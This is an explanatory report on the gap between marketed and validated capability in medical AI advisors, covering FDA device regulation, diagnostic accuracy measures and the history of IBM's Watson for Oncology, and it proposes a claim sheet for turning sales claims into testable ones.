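# Checking the claims made for AI advisors after deployment: lessons from cancer decision software and FDA device surveillance

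## What is claimed for an AI advisor and what has been shown

An AI advisor is software that gives a person, in medicine usually a clinician, a recommendation or risk estimate to accept or reject. Some advisors flag brain scans that may show a stroke so that a radiologist opens them first, and others use a heart tracing to estimate whether the heart is pumping weakly. Newer ones run on language models (software that generates text) and answer doctors' questions about diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these products as medical devices, which makers cannot sell without its authorisation.

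Companies' claims about such software can differ from its test record. Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical images, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions. As the FDA understood it, the company argued in part that a maker with one product through review knows how to build and test the next. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that, according to the FDA's own files, the agency had over several years put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code for computer-aided reading of scans. Each hold was partly due to deficiencies in the maker's performance testing or its results. Many of those makers already had an authorised product of the same general kind.

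Marketed capability is what the seller says or implies the system can do in advertisements, sales talks, demonstrations and press statements. Validated capability is what tests have shown the system does for stated users, patients and conditions. A seller can state a marketed capability without any conditions, but a validated capability always has them because each test is done at a particular site, on a particular set of patients, with a particular version of the software.

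### Why the two differ when nobody lies

Suppose a company truthfully reports that version 2 of its software found 90% of the lung cancers in 3,000 scans from two university hospitals. Its sales staff then tell a rural clinic that the product "finds 90% of lung cancers". Their claim also covers other scanners, other patients and whatever version the clinic installs, and the company has no results for any of those.

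An AI advisor's task is often narrower than the claim made for it. In radiology, detection software searches an image and marks suspicious spots, while diagnosis software scores a spot that the user has already picked out. A brochure could advertise either product as help with "detecting cancer." In its April letter the FDA said that the methods for evaluating one do not work for the other. A good score on spots that radiologists chose does not show whether the software would find the spots they overlooked.

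*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that software trained on one population may perform poorly in another with different characteristics. It may also perform poorly on rare disorders, or for some racial groups, even when its average over all patients looks good. A company that publishes only the average can therefore be honest and still not tell a particular hospital how well the software will work for its patients.

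A test result comes from a particular version of the software, and a buyer who does not know which version was tested cannot tell how much of the result still holds. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which always return the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from the data they process and so may come to behave differently from the product the regulator saw. Makers revise locked software as well. The FDA allows them to file a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future modifications they may make without a new application.

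A product can get worse after launch even if nobody modifies it, because of drift, which is a change in inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that alters performance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and health care infrastructure among its causes. The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for much the same thing, while Babic and colleagues reserve "concept drift" for a changed relation between patient characteristics and the condition, and call a change in the characteristics alone "covariate shift".

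The FDA added that makers now evaluate many AI devices mainly by testing them on cases already collected (retrospective testing) or on fixed sets of test cases (static benchmarks). These tests give a baseline, but the agency says their design does not allow them to predict how a device will behave in a working hospital.

### The measures, on invented numbers

Most claims about advisors come down to a few measures, which one small table of invented numbers can define. In this example, researchers test software that flags scans for suspected cancer. They run it on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease.

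| | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Software does not flag it | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 900 of 1,350, or about 67%.

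An advertiser would probably quote accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Here that is 9,450 of 10,000, or 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anyone would score 90% on the same patients.

Positive predictive value is the measure that a doctor with a flagged scan in front of them cares about, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. The formula is:

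PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, which is 10% in the table. If a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the software finds 90 of the 100 cancers among 10,000 patients. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 patients without cancer, giving 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so the positive predictive value drops from 67% to about 15%. In a screening programme where 0.2% of people have the disease, the value would be about 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every cancer found. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because people who come for screening tend to have earlier and less obvious disease than people a doctor has already referred.

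The table also leaves out the choice of threshold. Most advisors compute a score and flag a patient when the score is above a threshold that somebody has set. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If the software in the table gave only a yes or a no, its curve would have a single corner and its AUC would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.925.

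A buyer can infer from a high AUC that the software ranks patients well, but not which threshold it uses or whether its risk estimates are accurate. Risk estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the disease occurs, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have it. Suppose the software labelled every patient it flagged "67% risk". That label would be well calibrated in the population of the table, but in the clinic with 1% prevalence it would overstate the risk more than fourfold, even though sensitivity, specificity and AUC were unchanged.

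The table's columns depend on someone having decided which patients had cancer. The answer treated as correct when a system is scored is called the reference standard, and it may be a biopsy result, later follow-up or the judgement of an expert panel. In its April letter, the FDA gave choosing an appropriate reference standard as an example of work that does not carry over easily from one use to the next. If the columns record only what the treating doctors chose, the table measures concordance, which is agreement with those doctors rather than correctness. That distinction matters a good deal for IBM's Watson for Oncology, an advisor on cancer treatment.

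Hospitals also usually lack the reference standard when they use the software. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice any change in the software that affected safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, replying that a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy, and that the patient's true state may come to light only after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The agency's argument seems right, and it applies beyond radiology. Users can notice when an advisor crashes or gives nonsensical answers, but a plausible wrong answer is hard to tell from a right one.

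### How a medical AI product reaches the market

The FDA authorises most AI devices through 510(k) clearance, which permits the sale of a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of the agency's public list, which found that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised between 1995 and December 2025, or 96%, took this route.

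In a 510(k) review, the maker has to show that a new device is as safe and effective as its predecessor. It can often do so with tests on stored cases, without a prospective clinical study, which enrols patients first and then follows what happens to them. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, therefore treats authorisation and clinical validation as separate questions. A hospital that reads "FDA-cleared" as "shown to help patients" assumes the device can do much more than has been validated, even if the maker never claimed it.

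Evidence that AI medical devices benefit patients is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss trials registered under another product name and unpublished tests in the makers' applications, most of which the FDA's public summaries leave out. Also, some devices only sharpen an image and don't need a mortality trial. Even after generous allowance for both points, 3 out of 1,357 is very few.

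The FDA's list of AI devices is growing fast. The agency had authorised 950 by August 2024, according to Babic and colleagues. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of its device centre, has an entry for an update to the list on 4 September 2026 but gives no total. Among outside counts, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives 1,614 entries for the updated list, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also gives a total above 1,600.

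That figure is not a count of the AI advisors in American medicine. The FDA says on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and that the list is not comprehensive. The list includes whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines as well as software that gives advice. Each entry is an authorisation, so a product can appear more than once, as the uMR 680 scanner and the BrightHeart View Classifier both do within 2025. The list also omits advisors that the FDA does not regulate as devices.

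The rules are still changing. The September news page also has a notice about exempting radiology software of the kind in Harrison.ai's petition, so the April refusal may not be final. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. The agency asked for comments by 19 October on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

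Once a product is in use, the FDA learns of problems mainly through adverse event reports, which describe a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. Manufacturers must file these reports in certain cases. A problem may also lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer removes or corrects a marketed device that breaks a law the FDA enforces, sometimes with only a software fix. Babic and colleagues argue that neither drift nor poor results in one group of patients fits well into the category of "malfunction", which the reporting system inherited from hardware.

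If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 200 cancers instead of 100 among the 10,000 patients in the invented table. Each miss would look like the ones the hospital already expected, so clinicians would have no particular reason to report it, and only a count could reveal the change. Anyone who buys, audits or regulates an AI advisor therefore needs to know how to check, after deployment, whether the system does what its seller claimed, and what sort of failure report would expose one that does worse than its demonstrations.

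## What happened with Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was an AI advisor that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM developed it from Watson, the computer system that beat human contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2012 IBM signed deals with two American cancer hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (MSK) trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM then sold around the world. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, paid IBM to help build a separate Watson-based advisor, which never went into clinical use.

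Much of what the public knows about Watson for Oncology comes from Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters at the medical news site STAT. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints their first investigation, from September 2017. Their second, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), drew on leaked internal IBM slides.

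### How doctors trained it

A doctor or nurse entered facts about a patient and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The software listed treatments, with its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. Ross and Swetlitz found that the recommendations came from doctors at MSK and that the software searched the medical literature only for supporting material. It supplied journal articles with the list, which gave the impression that the recommendations came from the literature.

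Low (2018), in *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*, reposted a Wall Street Journal investigation by Daniela Hernandez and Ted Greenwald that describes how Watson for Oncology was trained. MSK's specialists ranked the important features of a medical history, such as the tumour's location, and the studies of each therapy. They then compared the software's answers on test cases with their own, and IBM's engineers adjusted the software until the answers matched.

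Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a bladder cancer training session with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The group had to decide what the software should recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The software required a colour rating, so the group had to choose one even though the radiation oncologist complained that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence."

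The articles did not always help a user see how good the evidence was. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally gave taxanes only when it had. The study Watson cited covered patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and Kang could not find out why Watson had applied the result to his patients.

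In the terms of the previous section, the reference standard was the preference of a few MSK doctors. The software was not trained on patient outcomes such as survival, so at best it could reproduce those doctors' choices, and it could not discover that another treatment worked better.

### What IBM said it did

IBM marketed the software as capable of much more than that. One of its sales representatives said that it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation that Low reposted, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, predicted on CNBC in June 2017 that Watson would diagnose and treat most of the diseases that make up 80% of the world's cancer. When Ross and Swetlitz published three months later, doctors and engineers had trained the software in seven types of cancer after nearly six years of work. IBM said it would cover 12 by the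 end of the year, and that these 12 made up 80% of the world's cases. Rometty's percentage therefore seems to describe how common the cancers on IBM's list were, not how well the software handled them. Watson for Oncology also did not diagnose anyone, since the doctor had to supply the diagnosis.

IBM's claims about the training data are harder to excuse. Product information on its website, dated 15 February 2017, described Watson for Oncology as analysing patient data against "thousands of historical cases". John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, told an IBM event in about May 2018 that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results." According to an internal IBM presentation of July 2017, MSK's doctors had made up the patients in the training cases.

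MSK told STAT that it had started with real patients' records in 2014 and that IBM later judged the invented cases, meant to represent groups of actual MSK patients, more suitable. However, the 2017 investigation describes later bladder cancer sessions in which doctors would enter real cases. Even if IBM used some real cases throughout, Kelly was wrong to say "all".

Hospitals using the product also misunderstood it. K. Adam Lee, the medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, said in June 2017 that his team described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, the chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, thought it held data on how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Scientific American reported that neither description was accurate. When the reporters asked about bias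 from relying on one hospital, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division, said that the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the result of long experience with rare cancers.

### Price, hospitals and patients

IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought. Some hospitals also paid consulting fees, and linking the software to electronic medical records was expensive. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in the data. Manipal Hospitals, an Indian network of 15 hospitals, adopted the product in 2016 for a multimillion-dollar fee spread over five years.

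Sales began in about 2014. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two American hospitals had adopted it. In July 2018, IBM gave larger figures of 13 cancers, 230 hospitals and more than 84,000 patients. STAT's article that month and Advisory Board's summary, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, gave 230 as the number of hospitals using Watson for Oncology.

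*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes more of IBM's own statement, which attributed the hospital and patient counts to "our oncology and genomics offerings". In an August letter that appears in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, Kelly specified that the counts combined three products: Watson for Oncology, a tool that matched patients to clinical trials, and Watson for Genomics, which suggested drugs based on a tumour's genes. Only the figure of 13 cancers refers to Watson for Oncology alone.

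Calculating how often Watson for Oncology gave bad advice would have required a separate count of its cases, which IBM's totals did not provide. IBM also did not define "supported care" or "touched", the terms it used for the 84,000 patients. Either could mean only that someone had once entered a patient's details.

Kelly gave the Journal one figure on Watson's effect, saying that its recommendations had changed care in 2% to 10% of cases. The Journal put this at roughly 1,680 to 8,400 patients, which is 2% to 10% of 84,000, so its estimate used the total for all three products. The estimate also does not show whether the changes helped. At Manipal, doctors had stopped running every patient through the software because it usually agreed with them. By 2018 they were using it on about 30% of patients, and it influenced care in 9% of those, or less than 3% of all patients.

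### The complaints of 2017

Some of the doctors Ross and Swetlitz interviewed in 2017 found the product useful. S. P. Somashekhar, an oncologist at Manipal, valued getting an answer in seconds that usually matched the one 20 physicians had taken a week to reach. The doctor who ran the Watson programme at a South Korean hospital liked that junior doctors could use the survival figures on the screen to challenge senior ones. An oncologist at Jupiter said the articles gave him more confidence in a treatment he had already chosen.

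Complaints from outside the United States were mostly that the software's advice reflected American practice. Oncologists at one Danish hospital agreed with its recommendations in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, told IBM that the software gave too much weight to American studies. Researchers reported at a 2017 conference in South Korea that the country's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. A doctor in Taiwan, where hospitals use American guidelines, found the advice useful but said that his patients often received lower doses.

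IBM replied that hospitals could customise the system. But Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, had found that his oncologists saw little point in teaching the software their own guidelines and then getting the same guidelines back.

Chen also described the hospital where the product seemed to do the most good. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which his company majority-owned, had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. He may well be right that patients there did better than they would have under generalists working alone, but nobody had measured it. IBM and MSK both stressed that a physician's judgement stood between the software and the patient. This safeguard was weakest at UB Songdo, where doctors relied on the software most and were least able to notice a bad recommendation.

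### The leaked slides

In slides presented on 26 June and 27 July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides circulated widely among the division's managers. STAT obtained portions of them and published its account in late July 2018.

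In his slides, he traced many of the problems to the training. One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer, using between 106 hypothetical cases for ovarian cancer and 635 for lung cancer. The team had set these numbers "without statistical input". Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so 106 cases would cover at most about a tenth of the combinations, and the software would have to extrapolate to the rest. MSK's recommendations also sometimes differed from those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines American oncologists often consult.

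The best-known example concerns a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. Bevacizumab's most prominent safety warning is that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. MSK said it believed that the recommendation came up during system testing and that the patient was not real.

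Hypothetical cases are not necessarily a bad way to train such software. MSK argued that old records reflect old standards of care, and that invented cases can include treatment options its own patients had not received. Experts STAT consulted thought the method could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. One of them, Jonathan Chen of Stanford, wanted to see that tested. The more serious problems seem to be that there were few cases, that one or two people decided the right answers, and that IBM told customers something else.

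Norden also quoted customers, including a doctor at Jupiter who had told IBM that the product was "a piece of s—" and said, "We bought it for marketing". The doctor said the hospital could not use it for most cases. Lee gave a broadly similar account of Jupiter's experience in public a year later. He told the Journal in 2018 that Watson rarely affected treatment there, because the doctors generally agreed with it, but that it had helped to attract patients. In June 2017, around the time of Norden's first presentation, DiSanzo had told STAT that physicians would revolt if she took the product away.

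Norden wrote that IBM's studies of how often the software agreed with doctors had a design that made negative findings unlikely. He expected sophisticated users to ask for proof that the product saved money or improved care, and he doubted that it would do either. Yet he advised against a rigorous study, which he called "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best" with the product already on sale. In STAT's first article, he had defended the lack of a trial by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because everyone can see what happens without a parachute, whereas oncologists often disagree about the best treatment and may wait months or years to learn who was right.

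The slides are more credible than a competitor's complaint because they were a manager's criticism of his own company's product, written for colleagues who could check it. However, STAT saw only parts of them, and "multiple examples" is not a rate. Norden also had some interest in the remedy, since he suggested that data from a company called Cota could improve the product, and he left IBM for a job at Cota in August 2017.

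STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. Morris, writing in Fortune, turned this into the stronger claim that "no patients were harmed", which the documents cannot support. Nobody has reported that Watson for Oncology harmed a patient. But if a patient with advanced cancer had died after a doctor accepted a poor recommendation, probably nobody would have seen the death as a software failure.

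### IBM's replies and the end of 2018

IBM answered the 2017 investigation with a blog post called "Get the Facts". Ross and Swetlitz report in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* that the company never asked STAT for a correction. In July 2018, IBM replied that the slides were "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product. It had issued 11 software releases in the past year, which added national guidelines for cancers from colon to liver. This objection may be fair, since the slides were a year old and Norden had himself proposed building on standard guidelines. But the statement, as STAT and Fortune quoted it, included no test results for the new releases, so a hospital could not tell whether they had fixed the problem.

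In a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 11 August 2018, Hernandez and Greenwald reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had halted or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, and that no published research showed Watson improving patient outcomes. They also noted that MSK did not use Watson for Oncology to care for its own patients. In IBM's *Watson Health* (2018), Kelly accused the media of distorting and ignoring facts.

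In the full letter, Kelly wrote that peer-reviewed research and users' feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. The letter's two specific examples were a contract extension by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a University of North Carolina study in which the software found new mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of patients. Both concern Watson for Genomics, so neither is evidence for the product that STAT had investigated.

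IBM sounded less confident internally. The morning STAT published the slides, an IBM executive told an internal meeting that Watson for Oncology had missed its revenue goals. The executive also discussed plans to add real patient data and to adapt the software to how doctors treat cancer in different countries, both of which critics had asked for. KFF Health News' *Head of IBM Watson Health To Depart Following Three Years At Helm* (2018) reported in October that DiSanzo was leaving and Kelly would take over.

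### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The hospital wanted software that would take in patients' records, research and treatment options, and help oncologists elsewhere match its own standard of care. The project started with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood disorders, and later added five types of leukaemia and then lung cancer. In October 2013, according to Fierce Biotech, the hospital presented the project as part of its "mission to eradicate cancer", and TMC's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) likened it to the first moon landing.

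Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a contract clause that would have paid IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from the system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, once the pilot became fully operational. The pilot never reached that stage, and IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. By then the contract stated that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited using it to treat patients.

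The University of Texas System audited the project that autumn and published the result on 31 January 2017, as Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* puts the total cost at more than $62.1 million. About $39 million of that went to IBM, and most of the rest to the consultancy PwC.

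The auditors examined procurement, contracts and compliance. They found that the hospital had awarded most of the agreements without competition, that some lacked proper approval, and that it had paid invoices whether or not the contractor had delivered the work. The hospital had also spent donations before receiving them, which left a deficit of $11.59 million. The project had bypassed the hospital's IT department. MD Anderson switched to a new medical records system in 2016, and nobody updated the advisor to work with it.

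The auditors did not examine whether the software worked. The trade magazine CIO quotes their warning that readers should not take the audit as an opinion on the software's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. So the audit cannot show that Watson gave bad cancer advice in Houston, and it does not cover Watson for Oncology, which IBM described as a separate effort.

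The audit contained one performance figure. According to the technology news site Ars Technica, oncology staff told the auditors that the lung cancer version had reached near 90% accuracy in internal pilot testing and needed significant updating before further tests. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes IBM as saying that "as reported in the state's finding, Watson achieved 90% accuracy". The auditors had only written down what staff told them. The passage does not give the number of patients in the test or identify who decided which answers were correct.

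Lynda Chin, who had led the project until she left MD Anderson in 2015, denied that it had failed. She told Xconomy that the system was a technical success and that the hospital should have governed it as research rather than as an IT purchase. She thought the contractors had met their deliverables, though these had changed since the contracts were written. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, accepted that research goals shift, but wrote that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. The university had spent $62.1 million on the project over four years.

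### Regulators, and who knew what

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist and author of a book on AI in health care, told STAT in 2017 that neither South Korea nor the United States required a clinical trial of Watson for Oncology before sale. Pilar Ossorio, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argued that IBM should have had to prove safety and efficacy first. Ross and Swetlitz reported that IBM had lobbied to exempt Watson from federal regulation. Some decision support software falls outside the FDA's device rules, so its makers have no duty to file adverse event reports. STAT's two investigations mention no FDA clearance for Watson for Oncology and do not establish whether the agency ever treated it as a device.

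The warnings became public slowly and by other routes. Thirteen months passed between Norden's first presentation and the article that revealed it. By IBM's count, the number of patients reached by its three cancer products nearly doubled in the first half of 2018 alone.

| Date | Who learned of a problem | What they learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2016 | MD Anderson and IBM | The Oncology Expert Advisor was not ready for use on patients | Their own contract (CIO) |
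| 31 January 2017 | The public | The state of that project and the hospital's procurement failures | University of Texas audit (Xconomy) |
| By mid-2017 | A doctor at Jupiter and other customers | The hospital could not use Watson for Oncology for most cases | Private complaints to IBM (STAT) |
| 26 June and 27 July 2017 | Managers at Watson Health | Unsafe recommendations, few and hypothetical training cases, weak studies | Norden's presentations (STAT) |
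| 2017 | Attendees at a breast cancer conference in South Korea | National insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most | Researchers' poster (Scientific American) |
| By September 2017 | Oncologists at a Danish hospital | They agreed with the software in about a third of cases | Their own unpublished comparison (Scientific American) |
| September 2017 | The public | Complaints from foreign hospitals and the lack of independent studies | STAT's interviews (Scientific American) |
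| Late July 2018 | The public | The contents of Norden's slides | A leak to reporters (STAT) |
| 11 August 2018 | The public | More than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk projects | Wall Street Journal investigation (Low) |

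## Turning a sales claim into one that can be tested

Suppose a salesperson tells a hospital that Watson for Oncology agrees with specialists on 93% of breast cancer patients. The figure comes from a study of 638 patients in India, one of 31 studies of cancer advisors (23 of them on Watson) that Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues reviewed in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (2023). But the hospital cannot test the claim, because the salesperson has not said what counts as agreeing, who the specialists were or which release of Watson the researchers ran.

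A claim sheet is a one-page restatement of a sales claim that adds the details the salesperson left out. It has nine entries: task, users, patients, comparator, reference standard, measure, threshold, software version, and the result that would count as failure. The buyer copies the seller's claim word for word, then fills in the entries from the seller's studies, contract and documentation. The buyer asks the seller about any entry that is still blank. If the seller does not answer, the buyer writes in what the hospital needs the software to do and tests that instead. The buyer should settle the failure entry before anyone runs the test, because people can interpret almost any result favorably once they have seen it.

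### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

The task entry describes the software's inputs and outputs. A buyer who had written "lists treatments for a patient with a confirmed cancer of a supported type" would have seen at once that this left out diagnosis, which IBM's chief executive had talked about.

A figure that is true for some users can be false for others, so a claim that leaves out the users can mislead. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) showed breast cancer cases to oncologists in New Jersey with and without Watson's advice. Breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their choices after seeing the advice, while oncologists from other fields changed about 39%. A hospital staffed by breast cancer specialists would be misled if it bought Watson based on the 39% figure.

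Agreement also depends on which patients are counted. One study in Oehring and colleagues' review found 77% agreement for breast cancer patients having drug treatment after surgery, and 27.5% for those whose cancer had spread. Researchers can also raise the figure by excluding patients. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, reported 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai after excluding cases that Watson did not support and patients who refused standard treatment, though a hospital cannot exclude such patients from its wards.

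The comparator is whatever the hospital would otherwise use, usually its own staff. When a seller reports how often its software agrees with doctors, the useful comparison is how often a second group of doctors agrees with them. An 80% agreement rate is about the best any software could do if two good cancer teams would choose the same treatment for only 80% of patients, but it is poor if they would do so for 98%. Few sellers report how often doctors agree with each other.

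The reference standard matters most when the seller chose it. If the software's own output counts as the correct answer, anyone who copies the software gets a perfect score. McNamara and colleagues scored the oncologists in their study this way.

A testable claim needs a threshold as well as a measure. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", so a researcher had to decide whether the middle group counted as agreement. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's ratings with the treatments that specialists at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, had chosen for 175 patients. Agreement was 44.0% if only "recommended" options counted and 66.9% if "for consideration" options counted too.

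If a claim omits the software version, a buyer may pay for a different program from the one studied. Aikemu and colleagues used releases 17.3 to 17.11, and the trainers in New York updated the database every month or two. The hospital also sent in eight suggestions during the study, such as not offering chemotherapy after surgery to patients over 80, and six of them led to updates. Agreement then rose in most treatment groups. The reported 91% agreement is therefore an average over several versions, and by the end the updates had partly adapted the software to that hospital's preferences, so another hospital has no reason to expect 91% on its first day.

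Aikemu and colleagues called 91% agreement "highly matched", and Mao and colleagues called 66.9% "mostly concordant", but neither group said in advance what figure would count as a failure. The Danish hospital that dropped Watson had found 33%. A figure that everyone would call a failure may lie somewhere between 33% and 66.9%.

### Four meanings of a good figure

Even a complete sheet can describe the wrong thing, because a high percentage may stand for any of four findings:

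- the software agrees with clinicians;
- its recommendations are correct;
- the people it advises make better decisions;
- patients do better.

Most published figures on Watson are of the first kind, known as concordance, and are a poor guide to the second. Suppose each patient has one right treatment, clinicians choose it for 80 of 100 patients, and the software agrees with the clinicians on 80. The software could be right for all 100 if it disagreed only where the clinicians were wrong and chose the right treatment each time. It could also be right for only 60, if it repeated all 20 of their mistakes and disagreed on 20 patients they had treated correctly. In general, if clinicians are right for a share *c* of patients and the software agrees with them on a share *a*, the software's share of right answers can lie anywhere from *a* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − |*a* − *c*|.

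Correct software may also fail to improve decisions. Doctors can ignore it, or follow it only when they would have made the same choice anyway. An advisor that always agreed with its users would change nothing, which is roughly why Manipal's doctors came to use Watson less. An advisor can help or harm only when it disagrees with its users, so a buyer learns more from a study of 50 disagreements than from the percentage of cases in which doctors and software agreed.

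Finally, better decisions may not lead to longer or better lives. Two treatments may work equally well, or the patient may be too ill for either to help.

### Agreement across hospitals and cancers

Watson's rate of agreement with clinicians was 12% for stomach cancer in one Chinese study, cited by Mao and colleagues, and 96.9% for lung cancer in another, cited by McNamara and colleagues.

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Watson agreed with clinicians in 81.5% of cases when treatments it rated "for consideration" counted as agreement, and in 52.7% when only "recommended" treatments did. The two figures cover different sets of patients because the first excludes a Korean study of 656 people that did not report "for consideration" separately, leaving eight studies and 1,807 patients. Seven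 of the studies gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 patients. Watson rated the clinicians' choice "recommended" in 55.2% of these cases, "for consideration" in 28.9% and "not recommended" in 9.6%, and did not support the remaining 6.3%. Counting "for consideration" as agreement therefore raises the rate for the same patients from 55% to 84%.

Two studies from Gachon University's Gil Medical Center in South Korea show the same gap. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) followed 69 patients, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) followed 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer.

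| Study | Cancer | Patients | Only "recommended" counts | "For consideration" counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian study in Oehring and colleagues | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Mao and colleagues, China | Colorectal | 175 | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, South Korea | Colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |

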